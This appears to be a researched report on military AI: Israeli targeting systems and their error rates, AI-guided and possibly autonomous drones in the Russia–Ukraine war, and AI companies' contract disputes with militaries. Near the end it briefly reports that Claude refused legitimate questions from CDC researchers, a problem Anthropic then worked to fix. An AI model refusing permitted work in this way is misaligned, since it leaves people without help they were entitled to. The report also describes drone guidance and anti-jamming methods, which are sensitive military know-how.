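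*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* summarises a fuller explanation that the military published in June 2024. According to the military, the Gospel points analysts towards objects that may have links to armed groups. It said the analysts must investigate these suggestions themselves and get an authorised officer's approval, and that the tools "do not generate orders for strikes".

Much of this is compatible with what the officers said. In both accounts, a person approves the strike, and staff can spend only 20 seconds on an independent examination that a directive requires. The denial that any system makes predictions about people is harder to reconcile with the military's earlier statements. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and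 set a threshold, that people made the final decisions, and that the machine had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture and its slides.

Under the definitions used for the American cases, the Israeli military's use of the Gospel is confirmed, and the lecture comes close to confirming a system that scores people. The automatic approval of Lavender's lists is reported but not confirmed. A claim that Lavender selected the target of a particular strike is an inference unless a record of that strike shows it.

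### What later reporting and research add

The NZ Herald also reports that Lavender produces a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. It adds that several officers had long worried that the technology concealed flaws, because reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. A commander reading such a report could not tell which claims needed more checking.

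Academic work in 2026 has mostly analysed the earlier testimony. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) attributes Lavender's contribution to Israel's coercive power to its integration with other military systems, loose definitions of a military target, and its 10 per cent error rate, a figure the paper takes from earlier sources. The documentary *Naza*, which won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026, presents soldiers' accounts of the army's methods, but its co-director Yuval Abraham is also a journalist at +972.

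Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises further testimony from intelligence veterans, which the newspaper Haaretz published in October 2026. The veterans confirmed that the army greatly loosened its rules after 7 October. One said that reservists with no intelligence background sat in the Targeting Directorate looking for minor targets, and marked people who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. This supports the claim that the army pursued low-ranking people and shows that staff could find some of them without a scoring system.

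Nobody outside the military has audited Lavender. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to them, but that the evidence suggests Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. By late 2026 the evidence that Israel had loosened its rules was stronger, but the figures of 37,000 names, a 10 per cent error rate and 20 seconds of review per target still rested on the 2024 witnesses' accounts.

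### What the reported numbers imply

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 flags were wrong, the list wrongly included 3,700 people. Checking every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, which 26 people could complete in one eight-hour day.

Checking each name for one hour would take 37,000 hours, or about 46 working days for a hundred analysts. An hour might be too short to establish that someone is a militant, but it would be enough to check who was now using a phone. The army could have done these checks if it had been willing to attack more slowly. One officer explained the choice by saying a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time.

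Both results are estimates, not counts of what happened, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and B. described only his own routine. The 3,700 also depends on a small sample. If staff checked 400 people, for example, chance alone would make any error rate from about 7 to 13 per cent plausible, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people.

Two other problems would probably raise the number. The sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also runs ministries and a police force, so some of the people flagged "correctly" may have been civilians. Whenever staff lowered the threshold to get more targets, they also added people identified with less confidence. B. said that under the broadest definitions, the system began to flag civil defence workers and police officers.

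### Why a small error rate can produce many wrong flags

The reported 10 per cent is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. It is easily confused with the share of all civilians flagged by mistake, which is much smaller. In an invented example, a population of 1,000,000 includes 30,000 fighters, and a system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
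|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 27,000 | 9,700 | 36,700 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 960,300 | 963,300 |

The system classifies 99 per cent of civilians correctly, yet 9,700 of its 36,700 flags, or about one in four, are wrong. Civilians outnumber fighters by 32 to one, so even a 1 per cent error rate among civilians produces thousands of false flags, which is known as the base-rate problem. For only one flag in ten to be wrong, the system could flag no more than about 0.3 per cent of civilians.

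If commanders then want more targets, staff might lower the threshold until the system flags 95 per cent of fighters and 3 per cent of civilians. It would then flag 28,500 fighters and 29,100 civilians, so more than half the flags would be wrong. The change would add 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians to the list. A commander could learn very little about these extra names from an accuracy test done before the change.

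### Software and policy

A strike can kill civilians even when its target was flagged correctly, because of decisions that don't require AI. Israel decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target regardless of rank, to attack many of them at home, and to accept a certain number of other deaths. Officers told +972 Magazine that the army also generally used unguided bombs against junior suspects to save expensive bombs.

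In a hypothetical set of 100 strikes on junior suspects, a 10 per cent error rate would mean that ten of the suspects were not militants. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would permit up to 1,500 other deaths. A perfect target list would spare the ten men and, if the army did not attack other houses instead, up to 150 people around them. Keeping the flawed list but cutting the limit to five would lower the maximum number of other deaths by 1,000. Real strikes may kill fewer people than the rules allow, but a limit this high can affect the death toll far more than the error rate does.

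The limits also broke with earlier practice. The officers said Israel had previously permitted no civilian deaths in assassinations of low-ranking militants. Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against the Islamic State, put the comparable US limit at 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. B. said Israel's limit for junior suspects fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made it hard to attack when a whole family was at home. He said the army later raised the limit again. The IDF denies that it set such limits by category.

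Some of the deadliest attacks did not depend on a target list from Lavender. On 31 October 2023 the air force bombed several occupied buildings in the Jabalia refugee camp to kill one commander, Ibrahim Biari, because intelligence staff knew he was underground but not beneath which building. Common Dreams reports that veterans told Haaretz the army had expected about 100 people to be killed or wounded, and that one of them later put the death toll at around 250. In *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, another +972 investigation, reposted by AURDIP, a military intelligence source said that when the army could not pinpoint someone in a tunnel, it attacked a radius of tens and sometimes hundreds of metres.

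The first days of bombing also came before Lavender's lists were approved. By the military's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that covers residential towers and public buildings. Sources told +972 Magazine that these attacks were mainly meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the air force's chief of staff said every one had a legitimate military target. The Gospel may have proposed some of these buildings as targets, but people had created the category years earlier.

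The software still mattered because it let the army apply a permissive policy to far more people. In earlier wars, an officer had to build a case against each person the army wanted to kill at home, and the list held a few dozen senior figures. B. said that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives and did not know who they were. An order to target all of them would have been much harder to carry out without a tool that could suggest thousands of names. Software also counted the civilians in each house, and +972 Magazine reported that its counts were inaccurate. A limit of five offers little protection if the software counts four people in a house that holds twelve. B. also described a psychological effect, saying that the machine "did it coldly" and made the killing easier.

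Faster production of targets explains at most part of the scale of the bombing. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, compared with 1,500 in 11 days in 2021. Kochavi's targeting machine was already running in 2021, yet intelligence sources said the air force ran out of targets of military value after ten days of that war. The tools may have improved by 2023, but the army had also widened its definition of a target, which gave the tools many more people and houses to identify.

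Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises an Israel National News opinion article in which Amy Neustein defends Lavender, arguing that Israel might have relied on less precise methods without automation. She points to the hostages, the pressure to finish quickly and the mistakes human analysts also make. That is possible, and a fair test would compare Lavender's error rate with that of lists drawn up by analysts, which the military has not published. But her argument assumes that Israel would have carried out a similar number of attacks either way. If drawing up lists more slowly had meant fewer attacks on junior suspects in their homes, it could have saved lives even with the same error rate.

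The evidence therefore suggests that policy was the main source of the harm and that software helped extend it. Like Minab, Gaza fits neither of the two models of the danger well, because the constant pressure for more targets came from the officers' own commanders.

A later +972 investigation traces that pressure to the top of the government, according to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*, a hostile summary by Turkey's state broadcaster. When the military chief Herzi Halevi reported 1,500 targets hit in the first 48 hours, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not 5,000. The summary also includes a claim that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after a flag. If that is true, no one can tell from the army's own records how often the flags were wrong. By August 2026,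 the army had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks.

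## AI-guided drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, much of the AI runs on the weapons themselves. Small attack drones carry cheap computers with software that can steer them the last stretch to a target after the pilot has lost contact. Both armies adopted this software largely because the other side kept jamming their drones' radio links, and each fix has since led to another countermeasure.

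The most detailed public account of the Ukrainian side is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Kateryna Bondar, who once advised Ukraine's government, wrote it using dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

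### Why jamming favoured onboard AI

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers into the target while watching live video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and a jammer drowns out both by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies.

Russian units use large jammers to disrupt wide areas, and portable ones to protect valuable equipment within roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour crosses 250 metres in ten seconds, so software has to replace the pilot for only about that long to beat a portable jammer. A very cheap computer can therefore be enough.

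Jamming was the main problem but not the only one. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. The video can also reach the pilot two or three seconds late, during which a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 30 to 40 metres.

### From lock-on to impact

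Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of Ukraine's most widely used targeting systems. The pilot enters a PIN before the flight, so Russian troops who capture the drone cannot use its targeting function. As the drone flies to the target area, the display shows how badly noise is affecting the signal. If the link starts to fail, the pilot can switch on cruise control, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone.

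Once the pilot finds a target, terminal guidance takes over. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target, such as a moving truck. One algorithm follows the truck through the video while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. If the truck drifts to the left of the image, the software steers left to bring it back. It repeats this correction until impact and doesn't need a radio link or satellite navigation. The module costs $50 to $100.

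Camera-based tracking needs a clear view of the target, which fog, rain, snow and darkness can hide from an ordinary camera. If the software locks on to a decoy, such as an inflatable tank, it will follow it just as it would a real one. The simplest trackers do not classify objects. The terminal guidance on Russia's Molniya drone, for example, looks for contrast and movement, so if the target passes behind trees and a similar vehicle comes out, the drone may well follow the wrong one.

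More advanced software recognises types of vehicle and, according to a CSIS study, spots some decoys and camouflage that fool people. But the study also lists decoys among the main obstacles to target recognition, and developers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy finds new disguises. Operators expect the drone to hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

The VGI-9 can reportedly hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says the country's AI drones "can't hit moving trucks yet". The two claims may differ because a good system on a clear day performs very differently from an average one at the front.

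A person chooses the target for a drone with terminal guidance, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon. That person can still be wrong, and once the drone loses its link to the operator, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. A drone that chooses its own target may attack something that no person has seen.

ZIR, another Ukrainian kit, automatically detects people, vehicles and artillery from a kilometre away. Software that can mark a truck for a pilot needs fairly little extra engineering to send the truck's position straight to the guidance system, so whether a person confirms the target is mostly a matter of policy.

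### Hit rates and the cost of a hit

The best-known estimate is that onboard guidance raises these drones' success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. It comes from Bondar's interviews, where several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that it was right. It is therefore an informed consensus rather than a measurement, and companies that sell drone software have an interest in a high number.

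The study also says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That is true only if the starting rate is about 20 per cent, since a rise from 10 to 70 per cent is sevenfold. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told Bondar that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. For those pilots, a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. A fair test would fly drones with and without terminal guidance against similar targets under similar jamming. It would also count drones lost before lock-on, since terminal guidance cannot save them.

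No newer measurement appears to have replaced these numbers. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* still repeated them in April 2026.

Even a much smaller improvement would pay for itself. The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate. The drone prices in this example are invented, but the $100 difference between them matches the highest price of The Fourth Law's module.

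| Drone and pilot | Price | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, average pilot | $500 | 15% | 6.7 | About $3,300 |
| Guided, as reported | $600 | 75% | 1.3 | $800 |
| Guided, much worse than reported | $600 | 40% | 2.5 | $1,500 |
| Unguided, skilled pilot | $500 | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |

For an average pilot, guidance is worth the extra $100 if it raises the hit rate from 15 to at least 18 per cent, so it would be worth buying even if the interviewees exaggerated a great deal. For a skilled pilot who already hits 40 per cent of the time, it has to raise the rate to at least 48 per cent.

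The comparison suggests that much of the software's value comes from replacing skill, which is scarcer than drones. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. Crews also need fewer flights per hit, which gives the enemy fewer chances to find them. However, the calculation counts every hit equally, even though a damaged tank may be back in service a week later.

Cheap weapons can be worth firing even if most of them miss. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that the Shahed, a long-range attack drone, costs $35,000 and hits its target less than 10 per cent of the time. Each hit therefore costs more than $350,000, but the paper still ranks the Shahed as the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal.

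### Measure and countermeasure

Terminal guidance is one way to counter jamming. Another is a fibre-optic cable that connects the drone to its pilot, leaving no radio signal to jam. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the cable's weight reduces the explosive load and flight time. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, writes that Russia's Molniya gets comparable protection from its guidance software without a cable.

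Use of the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, spread quickly. Civilian engineers and volunteers built the first ones from foam and plywood in garages, and reports of its use in combat began in May 2024. The Russian state then paid for mass production. The drone reportedly cost about $300 at first, compared with around $50,000 for the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian drone with similar capabilities. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and about 400 Lancets. Bondar says that every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has basic AI functions.

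An army that cannot jam a drone can attack the people and equipment that support it. Rubicon, a Russian drone unit and training centre founded in August 2024, targets Ukrainian antennas, satellite terminals and supply lines as well as drones.

Russia and Ukraine have had a similar contest over satellite navigation for long-range drones. Ukraine jams the satellite signals that guide the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, or replaces them with false ones. Russia responded with multi-element antennas, which can cancel interference from several directions at once (CSIS, 2026). A Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare still neutralised nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

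Some improvements in accuracy come from technology other than AI. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers credit this year's gains in the bombs' accuracy to modernised satellite technology.

Ukraine also began to use small interceptor drones against Russian drones. The interceptors cost roughly $5,000 each, compared with about $30,000 for a Shahed, according to Financial Express' *Iran using Russian-backed ‘Shahed Drone’ strategies to strike Gulf*. At those prices, Ukraine could launch two or three interceptors at every Shahed and still spend less than Russia.

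Russia responded with faster drones. The jet-powered Geran-5, which it first used in January 2026, can reach 600 kilometres an hour, compared with about 185 for the earliest Geran. An Air Force spokesman said Ukraine intercepts around 60 per cent of jet drones and 90 to 95 per cent of other types, according to Babel's *Iran asked Russia for advanced “Geran” drones*. On these figures, a jet drone is at least four times as likely to get through. *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) gives a slightly lower interception rate for jet drones. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said internal Russian documents showed how much Moscow plans to spend on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, which the article puts at $12 billion.

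Drone swarms, which coordinate their own attacks, could be the next step because they might overwhelm defenders without a pilot for each drone. The Russian company Kronshtadt has advertised swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no verifiable evidence that anyone had used them in combat. Ukraine had run only small experiments by 2025. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, its former commander-in-chief, nevertheless warned that the country had less than two years to master AI-powered drone warfare.

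This cycle fits the ecosystem model better than the American and Israeli cases do, because here the pressure to adapt comes more from the enemy than from an army's own leaders.

### Small firms and battlefield data

Ukraine's drone guidance software comes largely from companies that sell it separately from the drone. The ZIR kit, for example, is the size of a bar of soap, and its makers fit it to other firms' aircraft. Integration with a new model takes from several weeks to a month because engineers must adjust each design by hand. Selling the software separately lets a software firm improve its tracker without building aircraft and lets a drone maker switch to a better tracker.

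The firms save money by starting with open-source software. ZIR uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, and trained its recognition model on publicly available data. Many companies train small models on small, carefully chosen sets of images. These models run on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly when Russian troops change their camouflage.

The images used to train the drones' AI come from combat. Companies collect some from their own operations. The military also selects relevant material from the defence ministry's much larger collection and lets approved firms train their models on it in a secure environment. A country at peace would struggle to obtain such data. The data has also become worth stealing, and spies now target drone makers.

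CSIS argues that encrypted software helps Ukraine keep its lead, because an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needs longer to reproduce the code. That advantage is probably temporary, because Russian developers can use many of the same open-source tools and have found plenty of foreign chips. Bondar identified 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems, and American companies had supplied 57 per cent of the processors among them, despite sanctions.

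### Drones that may choose their own targets

The strongest evidence of a drone that selects its own targets concerns Russia's V2U. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the drone in June 2025 and said its main feature was the ability to search for and select targets autonomously (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). But Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) called the drone a significant step only "if these reports are true".

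Later wreckage made the claim more credible. The V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for AI work, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program for recognising objects in images. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, through which an operator could have controlled them. Those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. In a March 2025 interview about her earlier study, she had said that there were no "killer robots" on the battlefield yet (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

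The drone had no modem, so nobody could approve or stop an attack after launch. This does not prove that the drone chose what to hit, because a drone without a radio can also fly to coordinates entered beforehand. The recognition software makes it more likely that the drone searched for targets, but software that finds trucks might only correct the final approach to a place a person had picked.

In the most dramatic reported incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us allegedly left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. This does not clearly show that the drones acted autonomously, because V2Us apparently still had modems at that time and an operator might have redirected them. Outsiders would also find it hard to know what route the Russians had planned.

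Bondar suggests that V2Us recognise one another by wing markings, which would let six or seven fly together without radio, but she says this is an inference. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) says the drone has attacked groups of people at markets, but the entry's summary is AI-generated and adds no independent proof that software chose the targets.

Claims about other Russian drones vary in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone* cites a Ukrainian official who said the MS001, a Shahed variant, identifies targets on its own. Nvidia, whose computer the drone reportedly contains, replied that the product is not available in Russia and not designed for military use. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, describes a more limited capability in the newer jet Gerans, which amounts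 to terminal guidance on a larger and faster aircraft. An operator finds a target through the camera and locks on to it, and the drone then attacks automatically.

Ukraine's Hornet drone may also be an autonomous weapon. Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and that AI directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them (reported in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If no operator confirms the targets during the flight, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon. That would be a change from 2025, when Ukrainian forces told Bondar that people made all decisions to attack.

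By the standards applied to Maven and Lavender, both sides' use of terminal guidance is confirmed. The Hornet's software reportedly selects targets on its own, and wreckage examined by Ukraine, a party to the war, strongly suggests that the V2U's does too. No independent public evidence yet shows that software alone chose the victim of a particular strike.

### How many drones people still fly

Sceptics accept that onboard AI exists but think accounts of robot warfare exaggerate it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, argues that drones with machine learning still generally need an operator to identify a target or retrain the model for a new environment. They can perform tasks engineers have trained them for, but they cannot reason about unfamiliar situations.

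The numbers from 2024 support this view. Ukraine built nearly two million drones that year and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, or about one for every 200 built. Pilots would still have flown many of those 10,000 for most of the flight.

Several celebrated operations also involved more human control than the publicity suggested. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with only ground robots and drones, but people steered the machines remotely. Zelenskyy announced in April 2026 that unmanned systems had captured a position without infantry, but that does not show whether people were steering them. Ukraine's Lyutyi, a long-range drone that has hit Russian refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, while an operator mainly handles the final approach after studying a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. The Lancet's Russian manufacturer credited the drone with hitting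 a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought the Lancet's flight path looked human-piloted.

An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expected human operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. He warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error along the way and threaten civilians or friendly troops.

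The sceptics are probably still right that people fly most drones, but the share from 2024 is too old to be conclusive. The 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in one month of 2025 equal more than a fifth of Ukraine's 2024 order of AI drones, and Beskrestnov says that almost all the jet drones Russia now uses against Ukraine have the cameras that make lock-on possible. The sceptics' argument is also stronger against claims of full autonomy than against terminal guidance, which can change the outcome of an attack even if a person flies the first 99 per cent of the route.

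### From Iran to Russia, and perhaps back

Iran designed the Shahed drone, which Russia now improves every few weeks. Houthi fighters in Yemen first used it against Saudi Arabia in 2019, an early sign of how easily such weapons reach armed groups. Russia received its first shipment in August 2022 and then agreed to pay $1.75 billion to build the drone itself. At its two production sites, Russia replaced the Iranian engine, navigation equipment and warhead with other parts. In November 2023, one Geran, as the Russian version is called, flew with a portable power bank and a mobile modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. CSIS reports that engineers tested such improvisations in combat and put the successful ones into production.

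When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Russia had a better version of Iran's own drone. An American and a European official said in late March that Moscow was sending Iran a shipment that included upgraded drones, according to AP's *Russia is sending upgraded drones used in the Ukraine war to Iran* (2026). Both spoke anonymously and did not know how many drones the shipment contained. The American official was unsure which versions Russia was sending but said they might include drones that AI can pilot without a signal. A second European official could not confirm any transfer, and the Kremlin called similar reports false.

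There is little physical evidence that Iran has Russian Geran-2 drones. Geekweek's *Numer seryjny zdradza pochodzenie. Iran ma rosyjskie Gierań-2?* describes images of drone wreckage near the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates. Part of a serial number matches drones that Russia built in Izhevsk in the spring or summer of 2024, in a series with jam-resistant antennas. Nobody has authenticated the images, and fabricated pictures of a Russian antenna supposedly found in Cyprus had already circulated.

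Lenta.ru's *Точность иранских Shahed-136 связали с российской «Кометой»* (2026) relays a Reuters report from July that American intelligence suspected Russia of helping Iran attack CIA sites in the Gulf, with either target data or advanced technology. The article's suggestion that Iranian Shaheds now carry Russian antennas and terrain-based guidance is a guess from a Telegram channel. In September the Financial Times reported that Iran had asked for advanced Gerans, which does not show that it received any.

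Russia's experience with drones may matter more to Iran than a few truckloads of new ones, because Iran could apply it to the drones it already had. British defence intelligence judged that Russia had "almost certainly" given Iran training and intelligence before the war, including on drones and electronic warfare. A Western intelligence official later told CNN that Russia was also sharing targeting strategies from Ukraine, where it launches Shaheds in large waves that often change course to avoid air defences.

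Iran's opponents have also drawn on the war in Ukraine. Ukraine sent specialists to the Gulf to teach its interception methods, and the United States first used LUCAS, its own low-cost Shahed-type drone, in the campaign against Iran. Both sides in that conflict now use the Shahed's basic design. The AI guidance that Russia added to the Shahed may also have reached Iran, but nobody has yet shown that Iranian drone wreckage contains it.

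## AI companies as suppliers to the military

Both armies in Ukraine can build drone software from free code and run it on parts sold almost anywhere. The American and Israeli militaries, by contrast, get much of their computing from a few large technology companies, which can refuse a job or attach conditions to it. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each done so since 2018, and each time the customer turned to another supplier.

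### Google and Maven

In early 2018 Google was helping Maven's software recognise objects in drone video. That April the New York Times published a letter in which more than 3,000 employees asked the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned over the project, according to Gizmodo. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

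The protest probably succeeded because the contract was small compared with Google's other business, while the engineers who objected were hard to replace. It did Maven little harm, since Palantir took over and the programme grew. Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and has since signed an AI contract with the Pentagon. The protest's most lasting effect was to publicise Google's part in Maven, which the company had not announced before journalists and staff exposed it.

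### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Intelligence sources said the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft had already reviewed its work for Israel once and found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. After the report, it ordered a second review, which relied on the company's own business records because Microsoft does not read what customers store.

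On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the review had found evidence for parts of the newspaper's report. The company disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, citing terms that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Its other work for Israel continued. Employees had been protesting for more than a year by then, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them, so the newspaper's investigation seems to have influenced the decision more than the protests did.

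According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data out of a Microsoft centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article. The cut-off came seven weeks after the article. Sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, but Amazon has not publicly confirmed that it received the data.

### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is much better documented because it went to court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance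 of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

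Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The attack on Iran began a day later. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that today's AI is too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be vital and offered to help make them safer. He objected to mass surveillance because the law lets American agencies buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a picture of anyone's life.

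According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei said the two exceptions had not held up the military's use of Claude so far, so if both men were right, the dispute was over uses that nobody had yet requested.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who would decide borderline cases. Buying location data can be lawful and still amount to mass surveillance in Anthropic's sense, so a promise to obey the law would not settle the matter. The Pentagon worried that a supplier might object in the middle of an operation, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that no supplier would have a veto. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor's control over lawful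 military uses creates operational uncertainty.

A contract gives a supplier much less control than a veto would. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not see directly how the military used Claude. This finding weakens the Pentagon's case, but it also weakens Anthropic's, because a company that cannot see a breach of its terms has to trust its customer to respect them.

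### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Chief executive Sam Altman said it covered the same two concerns. The contract extract OpenAI published allows use for "all lawful purposes", but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. But the Pentagon's existing policy does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and senior review.

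Critics quickly made this point about the surveillance terms too. Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and in early March OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July the company described its limits without the conditions. The limits, as described, rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The public has seen only parts of the contract, which matters more than the company's summary.

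OpenAI kept some practical control. It said it would run the models in the cloud rather than on weapons or other devices, use its own safety software, and keep security-cleared employees involved. Its written limits are less strict than Anthropic's, but it may be better able to notice if someone breaks them.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. They ended in opposite results.

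| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

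In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. She also found the Pentagon's behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing the company to supply Claude, and his department kept negotiating after the designation, writing "we are very close here".

The appeals judges applied a more lenient test, which was whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable. According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on two pieces of evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The refusals are weak evidence about the military's version, because the California record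 shows that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Anthropic's statement about the operation is harder for the company to explain, because Amodei had said publicly that it never objected to particular military operations.

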